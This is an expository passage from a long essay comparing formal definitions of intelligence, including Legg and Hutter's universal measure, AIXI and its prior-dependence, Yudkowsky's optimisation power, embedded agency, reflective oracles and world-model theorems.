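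The charge of superfluity is weak. All real agents have limits, but those limits differ, and some agents use their resources better than others. MIRI imagines two agents that are equally able to shape the world to their preferences, but one needs far more resources. Υ gives them the same score if they follow the same policy, because the environment doesn't change while an agent computes its next action, however long that takes. Legg and Hutter could reply that in real life a slow thinker misses opportunities and so achieves less, but their formula doesn't account for computing time.

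A better argument compares a rat with a person who does equally well at every task. If brain tissue counts as a resource, Yudkowsky's division makes the rat hundreds of times as intelligent as the person, and hardly anyone would say that.

Υ already accounts for much of what makes evolution seem a strong example for Yudkowsky's definition. Natural selection learns by failing in the environment itself, so it would score badly on Υ, which favours fast learners. But Υ does not count the designs an agent tries and rejects internally. A machine that silently tried 10^44 designs before each action would score no lower for it. The two definitions therefore differ in whether they count the computation an agent uses, and much less in how they treat trial and error in the environment.

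Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Legg and Hutter agree that a key goal of AI research is to find algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation, which they call the efficiency of intelligence. This efficiency is close to what Yudkowsky calls intelligence, while their own measure of intelligence is close to his optimisation power. It seems better to report the two numbers separately, because a single quotient doesn't show whether a high score comes from great optimisation power or low resource use.

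Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". According to *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), "insufficient" means that the system has finite storage and processing time, must handle tasks that nobody specified before it was built, and has to work in real time. Chen points out that Wang's "adaptation" refers to effort more than outcome, so a system can make the fullest use of what it has and still fail.

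Wang would also reject Legg and Hutter's example of the unlimited computer. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he argues that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gains resources. If he is right, AIXI is a poor guide to how any real mind works, even one with an enormous computer. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of Wang's definition but think task success should count for slightly more, as it does when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

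The AI researcher Ben Goertzel stayed closer to Υ. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as the capability to achieve goals in environments, given a probability distribution over both. His "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" divides this by the computing resources used. That distribution supplies the weighting over domains that Yudkowsky left out, though someone still has to choose it.

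Researchers still propose definitions with a resource clause. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. It counts energy and memory as resources, as well as time. Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, it requires the system to have such internal structure, so it excludes a large random table.

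### The choice of outcomes and default

The owner of the switch panel scored 8 bits on the assumption that, without her, all 1,024 settings were equally likely. Real outcomes rarely form a finite list or have equal probabilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A score of 8 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a 1 in 256 chance of happening by default. If the panel were faulty and drifted into one of the four good settings a quarter of the time, reaching one would score only 2 bits.

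This is more sensible than counting, but someone has to supply the default distribution. A commenter on the essay observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default should make tacos less likely in a desert. Setting such a default requires already knowing a good deal about how hard it is to get things in different places, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. The commenter called finding the default distribution "the entire problem". *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) adds that the score depends on when the observer measures it. An agent that lets its situation get worse for a while in order to improve it later scores badly if measured too early.

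Even with an agreed default, the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although composing music seems much harder than printing a row of zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really is harder for someone guessing at random, and that it looks easy to us only because we see the solution at once. His reply is consistent, but it means that optimisation power measures how unlikely a result is by chance, not how much thought it took.

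A very capable agent can also get a low score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads the next time someone flips it. That outcome had a 50% chance anyway, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures its energy, to power a search for any sign that the coin survived. Yet Yudkowsky requires a good definition to recognise very high intelligence in anything that can build a Dyson sphere. The cross-domain clause may solve this problem, since such a machine could presumably hit much narrower targets if it had other goals, but that would mean scoring it by preferences it doesn't have.

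### How much better one outcome is than another

A preference ordering leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when chance is involved. Suppose there are eight outcomes, equally likely by default. The best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the third best about 1.4. One agent always gets the second-best outcome. Another gets the best or the third best with equal probability, and so averages 2.2 bits. By this measure the agent that gambles is the better optimiser, whatever the outcomes are. But if the best outcome is a slightly nicer dinner than the second best, and the third best is losing a leg, the gamble is foolish even by the agent's own values. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that comparing agents under chance requires numerical values for the outcomes, which makes optimisation equivalent to maximising reward or value.

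*Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses one way to include utilities, which is to measure each from the worst possible outcome. The score then depends on what share of the expected value above that minimum comes, by default, from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 10 and are equally likely. The best supplies two-thirds of the value, so reaching it counts as 0.58 bits. If a disaster worth −1,000 that can never happen is added, the best outcome supplies only about a third of the value above the new minimum, and reaching it counts as 1.58 bits.

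An earlier proposal by John Wentworth, which converts utilities into probabilities, has a different fault. Doubling every utility doubles the number of bits by which one action beats another, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed. The essay ends without a satisfactory measure.

### Preferences inferred from behaviour

If a mind wants one exact sequence of thirty coin tosses and brings it about, it exerts 30 bits of optimisation, but if the same sequence comes up and nobody wanted it, there was no optimisation. To distinguish these cases, Yudkowsky proposes that an observer should credit a system with preferences only when doing so makes the observations shorter to describe. Saying that something wanted the sequence doesn't shorten the description, because one still has to write out the sequence. Knowing that a friend is driving you to the airport does help, because you can predict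 where you will end up even if you can't predict the turns in an unfamiliar city. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it does is simpler than attributing a preference to it.

This is a reasonable safeguard against preferences invented after the event, but it does not always distinguish an incompetent agent from one with unusual aims. A strong chess player who deliberately loses to a child looks like a weak player who wants to win. In principle, her loss can count as successful optimisation under Yudkowsky's definition because she preferred to lose, but the observer must know that she did. Under Υ, losing would lower her score if winning earned the reward.

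The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that Legg's definition combines understanding how to do a task with being motivated to do it well. He uses "intelligence" only for the understanding. This fits ordinary speech, in which a lazy student can be very bright, but it makes intelligence harder to measure, because an observer sees only what understanding and motivation produce together.

### What counts as a resource

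Hanson told Yudkowsky that "simply 'dividing by the resources used' makes little sense", and Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". In Yudkowsky's own example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second is probably much better designed. A blind search would need about a trillion attempts to reach a 40-bit target, and about a trillion times as many to reach an 80-bit one.

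By the same arithmetic, an agent can raise its quotient by stopping early. Blind search takes two attempts on average to gain 1 bit, or 0.5 bits per attempt, and 256 attempts to gain 8 bits, or about 0.03 bits per attempt. An agent that stops as soon as it has a result in the better half therefore scores sixteen times as high as one that uses the same method to reach a result in the top 1/256.

Hanson proposed using an economist's production function, which describes how output on a task depends on each input. It would show how much output rises when an agent gets a little more of one input. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for minds whose preferences and internal workings are unknown. If a mind would rather have two extra units of processing than one of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be half as good at using its processors. Market prices would set the exchange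 rate between the two, but the measure of intelligence would then depend on the intelligence of the traders.

Information is an even harder resource to measure. Two copies of a file are about as useful as one, and Yudkowsky asked how much of a resource he had used if he wrote an essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories.

He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. If one mind needs less memory and the other less time, it may be impossible to rank them. Wang (2022) points out more generally, in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, that things can be comparable without being measurable, because the comparison may not cover every pair or there may be no natural unit. A partial ordering keeps what was right about the efficiency clause, including the verdict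 on evolution, but no longer gives intelligence a numerical value.

### Who pays for an inherited method

Suppose everyone agreed on a unit of effort. An agent gains 8 bits with 2 units of effort by using a method it learned from others, who spent 100 units discovering it. If we count only the agent's own effort, it scores 8/2, or 4 bits per unit. If we also count the effort of discovery, it scores 8/102, or about 0.08. The choice changes the score by a factor of 51.

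Yudkowsky came close to this question in 2008, when he suggested measuring "the degree of prior cognitive optimization required to achieve the same result" with equal or fewer resources, as an alternative to dividing by resources. This measure takes earlier work into account, but treats a large amount of it as a sign of high intelligence, so the 100 units would count for the agent rather than against it. It also doesn't specify who did the work, which affects how much credit the agent deserves. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that any agent powerful enough to matter will in practice already have undergone a great deal of cognitive optimisation "from some internal or external source", without specifying which.

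Yudkowsky's other comments favour counting the resources used by makers and users separately. He noted that Deep Blue's programmers used resources once to write the program, while Deep Blue has to search afresh in every game. The programmers were not superhuman chess players, and he did not think that evolution's success in building humans made evolution efficient. On this view, the resources used in discovery count only against the discoverers, and the agent's score is 4.

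One of his readers offered a definition of a resource that would support this: something that can serve several goals, but is no longer available for the others once it is used for one. Ten billion dollars fits this definition, but a method does not, because it is still available after use. It would also be strange to count the method as a resource, because an agent would then become more intelligent whenever a stranger learned the same method. If a thousand agents split the 100 units equally, each agent's share would be 0.1 and its score about 3.8.

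But leaving the inheritance out also produces a wrong answer. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, and if the only resource counted is the effort of typing the password, he does so very efficiently. Yudkowsky could count the money as a resource when the idiot spends it, and could add that a password works in only one domain. Neither reply covers writing, arithmetic or the experimental method, which are not used up and help in almost every domain. The cross-domain clause therefore excludes luck like the idiot's, but it still counts the most useful things people inherit as part of their own intelligence.

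## Theorems on the choice of weights and the separation of agent from world

Both definitions assume that one agent can do better than another over many kinds of problem taken together. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict this. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best known of them in 1997, showing that no problem-solving method beats blind search on an equally weighted average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter mention Bruce Edmonds as a critic who concludes from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Chollet similarly cited the theorem in his 2017 essay as proof that "general" intelligence does not exist.

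### Why equal weights matter

A game of three coin tosses shows how the theorem works. One player guesses that each toss will repeat the one before, another guesses that it will differ, and both call heads on the first toss. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, each player gets 1.5 guesses right on average. So does anyone else, because after any toss, half of the sequences still possible continue with heads and half with tails. But suppose the sequences HHH and TTT each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six each have a probability of 1/12. The player who expects repetition then averages 1.83 correct guesses, and the player who expects change averages 1.17.

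Υ gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem does not apply to it. Legg and Hutter accept that someone might prove a different limit on how high a computable agent can score, though they know of no such result. They add that if people scored above such a limit, this would prove that something in the human mind is uncomputable.

In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues instead that the real world contains patterns, so it doesn't matter how well a method would do in a world without any. Someone who really thought every sequence of coin tosses equally likely would still give tails an even chance after a thousand heads in a row. People can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because learning from past experience works there too.

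Yudkowsky compares four ways of predicting a coin. The narrowest always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats every bias as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it still gives tails 1/6. Within a few hundred tosses it predicts the 0.73 coin about as well as the first rule does, and it can learn any other bias too. A person is more general still and can see the pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule captures only that heads come up a third of the time. The most general is Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method of prediction behind AIXI, which can learn any pattern that a short enough program could generate.

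The loss from this generality is small. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives the observed sequence about an eighth of the probability that a constant 50–50 forecast gives it. If it lands heads 73 times, Laplace's rule gives the sequence about 6,500 times the probability that the constant forecast does.

The theorem therefore does not rule out general intelligence in a world with patterns. But Yudkowsky can rank his four predictors without saying how common each kind of coin is only because each predictor does nearly as well as the narrower ones on the coins that suit them. Agents with different strengths are harder to rank. If one is better at chess and another at finding food, comparing them with Υ requires a definite weight for each task.

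### Four bits can reverse a ranking

The weights in Υ depend on the reference machine, because the length of the shortest program for an environment depends on which machine runs it. Legg and Hutter regard this as a minor problem. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that translation program to an environment's complexity. They expect the translation program to be short for reasonable machines.

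The earlier example of the specialist and the generalist shows how much a short translation program can matter. Suppose a new reference machine runs environment C whenever its program starts with 1, and when the program starts with 0000, runs the rest as the old machine would. The translation program is only 4 bits long, but the weights change as follows.

| Environment | Old complexity | Old weight | New complexity | New weight |
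|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 6 bits | 1/64 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 7 bits | 1/128 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| **Specialist's Υ** | | **0.016** | | **0.5** |
| **Generalist's Υ** | | **0.234** | | **0.31** |

The specialist, which succeeds only in C, now beats the generalist, which still earns 0.6 everywhere. Neither agent has changed.

Complexity is an exponent in Υ, so four extra bits divide a weight by 16, although they would barely change the complexity of a string a million bits long. No weight can fall by more than a factor of 16 here, so every agent keeps at least a sixteenth of its old score, but the agents' ranking can still change.

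### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

An agent's prior is the set of weights it gives to environments before it has observed anything, and the reference machine determines AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter proved that what they call a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as that policy is expected to yield some reward.

Suppose the policy is to do nothing. The dogmatic prior gives a large weight, say 100 times that of the usual mixture, to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts and then never rewards the agent again. This environment and the mixture produce the same observations while the agent does nothing, so experience never changes their relative odds. If the agent acts, it has only about a 1% chance of any further reward, so acting is worth less than 0.01. AIXI therefore does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

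Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. When Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence, changing the reference machine shifts the bound on its mistakes by only a constant, because a predictor sees the right answer whether or not it guessed it. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but generally not those of actions it never tries. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, a dogmatic AIXI could keep to a policy that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

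Leike and Hutter's results also apply to Υ itself. An AIXI built with one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights. For any given AIXI, one can also choose weights that give it a low score. For example, 99.9% of the weight can go to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores less than 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores more than 0.999, so the measure depends almost entirely on the first action. It is also true that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

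For an agent with a fixed lifetime, there is a machine on which all policies get the same score, so every policy is optimal. Each of the machine's programs begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All these strings are equally likely, so the agent's choice of actions does not affect its score.

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result doesn't depend on the weights, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and another that competes with it, they find a point where the two would act differently and construct an environment that from then on gives full reward to the first and none to the second. This environment is computable however poor the first policy is, so the second can't do at least as well in every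 environment.

These proofs use machines designed to produce bad results, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. They don't show that switching between machines a programmer would ordinarily choose changes which of two familiar agents counts as more intelligent. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller had universal computers simulate each other, with probabilities based on the lengths of their translation programs, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Requiring short translation programs doesn't solve the problem either, because the dogmatic machine in the example needs at most 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, and someone still has to choose the ordinary machine.

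Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does. BayesExp eventually performs as well as possible on average in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where the best remaining policy is easy to find but yields very little reward.

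Legg and Hutter wanted to keep human choices out of the weights, but the weights depend on a reference machine that someone has to choose. Engineers who know that their agent will face environment C can pick a machine that describes C in one bit, which gives C a large weight. The knowledge of C that they built into the agent then counts under Υ as the agent's own general intelligence.

### Whether simple environments should count for more

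Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, they would still need a reason to give simple environments more weight. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with success in many environments, but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague, and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find simplicity and complexity together, as when elementary particles combine into planets and organic molecules into mammals. Dominitz and Manski also ask why a scientist should choose one hypothesis at all, instead of reporting what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

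The last complaint does not apply to AIXI, which drops a hypothesis only when the evidence contradicts it, a principle Hutter attributes to Epicurus. Legg and Hutter's definition of simplicity is also exact once a machine is chosen, so the charge of vagueness becomes the problem of choosing the machine.

The rest of the objection has a mathematical reply. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, and if the weights of an infinite list add up to no more than 1, they must eventually become tiny. Nearly all very complex environments therefore get very little weight under any scheme. But this argument doesn't show that each extra bit should halve the weight, or that a 2-bit environment should count for more than a 6-bit one.

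Dominitz and Manski themselves quote a defence of Occam's razor by Tom Sterkenburg. He argues from machine learning theory, without assuming that the truth is simple, that preferring simple hypotheses is a good way to learn. His argument gives an agent a reason to prefer simple hypotheses, but it is a weaker reason to give simple environments most of the weight in a measure of intelligence, as Υ does.

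Dominitz and Manski prefer to begin with decision theory, where the first step is to rule out any action if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. They admit that there is no single best way to choose among the rest. Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality means that this first step would never rule out a policy if it were applied to whole policies over all computable environments. So without weights, nobody can say that AIXI is better than an agent that does nothing.

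Yudkowsky gives the best reason for favouring patterns, which is that our own world has them. But this reason supports weights based on the regularities we find here, and those weights may not rank environments in the same order as their program lengths on any particular computer.

### An agent outside its world

Whatever the choice of weights, the definition of Υ also assumes that the agent exchanges symbols with its environment and follows a policy that nothing in the environment can alter. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. They compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running his brain.

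A real agent is part of the world it acts on, a situation that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant called embedded agency in 2019. Such an agent has no clear boundary across which it exchanges symbols with the world, and it is too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. It can think about and change its own workings, and its parts may work towards different ends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adds a social reason for an agent to model itself as part of the world. Other agents form beliefs about it, so to predict them accurately it must consider what they expect it to do.

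Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, tried to measure the intelligence of such an agent. They worried that an agent might take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or computer. They first combined Legg's measure with Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which scores a program by how well it does on a given computer with limited time and memory. They then moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next version, but the environment determines the actual next version. Finally, they let the environment do the agent's computing.

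The result is shorter than the formulas it replaces:

**V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]**

Here πₜ is the agent's entire code and memory at step *t*, and ρ gives the probability of each possible next state given the earlier ones. The utility function *u* assigns the sequence of states so far a value from 0 to 1, and γₜ determines how much step *t* counts. V is the total value expected from then on. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest V among all programs up to a fixed length.

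The formula has no actions or observations because the agent and environment no longer take turns. One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial arrangement is the one whose heart survives longest on average, so the agent may have to learn about the gliders and avoid them.

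Unlike Υ, this measure takes thinking time into account, because a glider may reach the agent's heart if the agent thinks for too long. The environment can also damage or improve the agent's code. The agent can in principle predict this, whereas AIXI cannot form the hypothesis that someone will replace its program.

The agent becomes hard to identify in Orseau and Ring's formula. Its boundary may blur or vanish after the first step, and they ask which part of the computation is the agent. The programmers make the only real choice in the formula, the choice of π₁, and they are part of the environment too. An environment that contains the agent's code can also discriminate against that agent. For any agent, there is an environment that never rewards it and always rewards every other agent, so no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

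Wyeth and Hutter think this approach captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The formula also doesn't specify ρ or *u*. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution for ρ, adjusted by what we know about the world, which again raises the question of how to choose the weights.

Wyeth and Hutter tested a smaller change, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts only what the environment will return, whereas joint AIXI treats its actions and observations as one sequence and searches for programs that could have produced all of it. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but apparently no one had analysed it in detail.

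The proof uses an environment in which each reward equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI's prediction method learns this rule, but joint AIXI's can fail to learn it fully if the actions follow certain uncomputable sequences. However, an adversary chose those actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. A standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1 lets joint AIXI's method learn any computable deterministic environment. So the proof confirms that the method has a weakness, but it doesn't show that the agent would behave badly.

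### A world that contains other agents like itself

Joint AIXI has this difficulty because AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable. Its hypotheses therefore exclude its own behaviour and that of a second AIXI, so none of them correctly describes a world containing another AIXI. Hutter called its likely behaviour in human society "essentially unexplored terrain".

Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly in the same game, learn about each other, and always choose what looks best given their beliefs. They proved that if each player's prior gives some probability to what the others actually do, the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only his own strategy. They called this condition a grain of truth. The problem is to find a large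 set of strategies such that a player who believes the others use strategies in the set will also use one himself.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so the set has a grain of truth. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may not be in it. This is typical, because an agent that learns about a set of possible opponents usually has to be more powerful than all of them.

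The grain-of-truth problem affects AIXI more than it affects Υ. Suppose that the rules of a game and the other players are all computable, as people and machines presumably are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program can then simulate the whole game from one player's point of view, so the game counts as a computable environment. Dealing well with other people can therefore raise an agent's Υ score, though it may not raise it much, because an environment that needs a long program to describe another agent has a tiny weight, as chess does. The problem does make AIXI a poor guide to how equally intelligent agents would treat each other.

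### Reflective oracles

Two programs can't predict each other by simulation, because A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. Self-prediction also leads to a form of the liar paradox. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives the example of a program that returns 0 if it returns 1, and 1 otherwise. The solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether the probability that some program will output 1 is greater than a given number, even if that program also uses the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals the number, in which case it may answer at random.

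Leike and colleagues show how this removes the paradox. A program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Neither fixed answer can be right. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may answer at random in this borderline case, so there is no contradiction.

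They then considered all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. An agent that learns about this whole class and acts optimally on its beliefs can itself be computed with the oracle, so the class includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind, and every such agent has a grain of truth. An ordinary program can approximate the oracle by giving answers that get closer and closer to the right ones, although nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

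A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn the rules, and badly chosen weights can harm a group of agents as well as a single agent. Leike and colleagues consider matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. With dogmatic priors, the first player can keep choosing heads, heads, tails forever while the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each expects disaster if it departs from its own.

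To avoid this, the agents can use Thompson sampling, in which each agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts for a time as if it were true. The agents then explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable multi-agent environment, even if they don't know the rules at the start. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later acknowledged that the 2016 paper had not stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly, because it had concentrated on Thompson sampling. They supplied a proof for players who know the game and simply do what looks best given their beliefs.

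Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. It can reason about agents as powerful as itself, and it is easier to approximate than AIXI has been shown to be. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation and makes it unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve its own program.

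### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues, a group at Google that includes Hutter, use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents consider possible universes that each include the agent, whereas AIXI considers possible environments. An agent's own actions can then be evidence about what others will do.

This changes how it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Under standard game theory, each player should defect, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues expect a copy to choose as they do, so they compare 3 with 1 and cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational or confuses evidence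 with causes, but the two copies do get more reward than two defectors.

The agents don't need to see each other's code to reason in this way. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies of it take only slightly more, while two unrelated agents of that length take about 2,000. A prior that favours short programs therefore makes each universe with copies far more likely than any particular universe with unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always leads an agent to expect some connection between its own policy and the rest of the universe.

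Υ cannot test every agent on this game. An environment in Legg and Hutter's formula responds to what the agent has done, whoever the agent is, so no environment can pair each agent with its own copy. It can only give every agent the same opponent, and in a single round against a fixed opponent, defecting always earns more.

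## Whether success across many goals requires a world model

Neither Legg and Hutter's formula nor Yudkowsky's has a term for a world model, so neither explicitly requires an agent to have one. But since 2024, several researchers have proved theorems showing that an agent that does well at enough long tasks must have a model of its surroundings encoded in its behaviour. The theorems don't show that the agent learned the model or uses it.

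### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes the clearest example of good performance without a model, a machine that converses from a look-up table. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next reply. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what one particular person, such as an aunt, would have answered.

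This machine would pass a one-hour Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typing to both. Block concludes that it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. If that is right, the example does not count against judging intelligence by behaviour.

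The list would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block gets this figure by starting from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, then supposing that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred. He argues that it doesn't matter that nobody could build the machine, because a claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every logically possible case. The list would run out after an hour, but that isn't a good objection either, since people can't continue a conversation for ever.

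The same difficulty applies to Υ. Because the rewards and the weights both have finite totals, nearly all of an agent's score comes from a finite number of environments and cycles. If each cycle allows only finitely many observations and rewards, a large enough finite table of AIXI's actions would score arbitrarily close to the maximum, although nobody could compute its entries.

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, scores an agent by its results, however it gets them. They mention a proposal by Dowe and Hájek to make the Turing test require a compressed representation of the subject matter, which would exclude look-up tables, but Υ has no such requirement. Yudkowsky's definition excludes look-up tables if memory counts as a resource, because they need an astronomical amount of it.

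Block had considered a similar amendment, based on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's idea that an intelligent system has to avoid searches that grow exponentially. He answered that anyone who adopts it concedes his point that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His answer also applies to Yudkowsky's definition, because it can give different scores to two agents that behave identically.

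### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If the title were accurate, no agent could succeed without a model.

But the theorem proves much less than that. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, say it shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed set of responses as a model. An agent that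 does the same thing in every state, such as a heater stuck on one setting that happens to suit the room, would therefore have a model by their definition.

Virgo and colleagues proved a version that holds more widely. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of good states. An observer can consistently describe any such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them when its sensor readings change. For the stuck heater, the observer can attribute a permanent belief that the temperature is somewhere in the right range. This counts as a model under the theorem, but it is trivial and depends on how the observer interprets the heater.

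The original theorem still misleads people. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) "grants entirely" that regulation requires an internal model, and disputes only whether such a model is enough for consciousness. Neither version of the theorem shows that regulation requires more than a trivial model, because each concerns a single task. A designer can build a device for one task without giving it any other knowledge. It is harder to build an agent that way when it must handle many tasks in the same world.

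### How to read a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals has an accurate world model encoded in its policy. They present this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that robots do not need internal models because the world is its own best model.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees which state it is in, is told its goal, and never acts at random. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and then immediately turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

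The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

**P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)**

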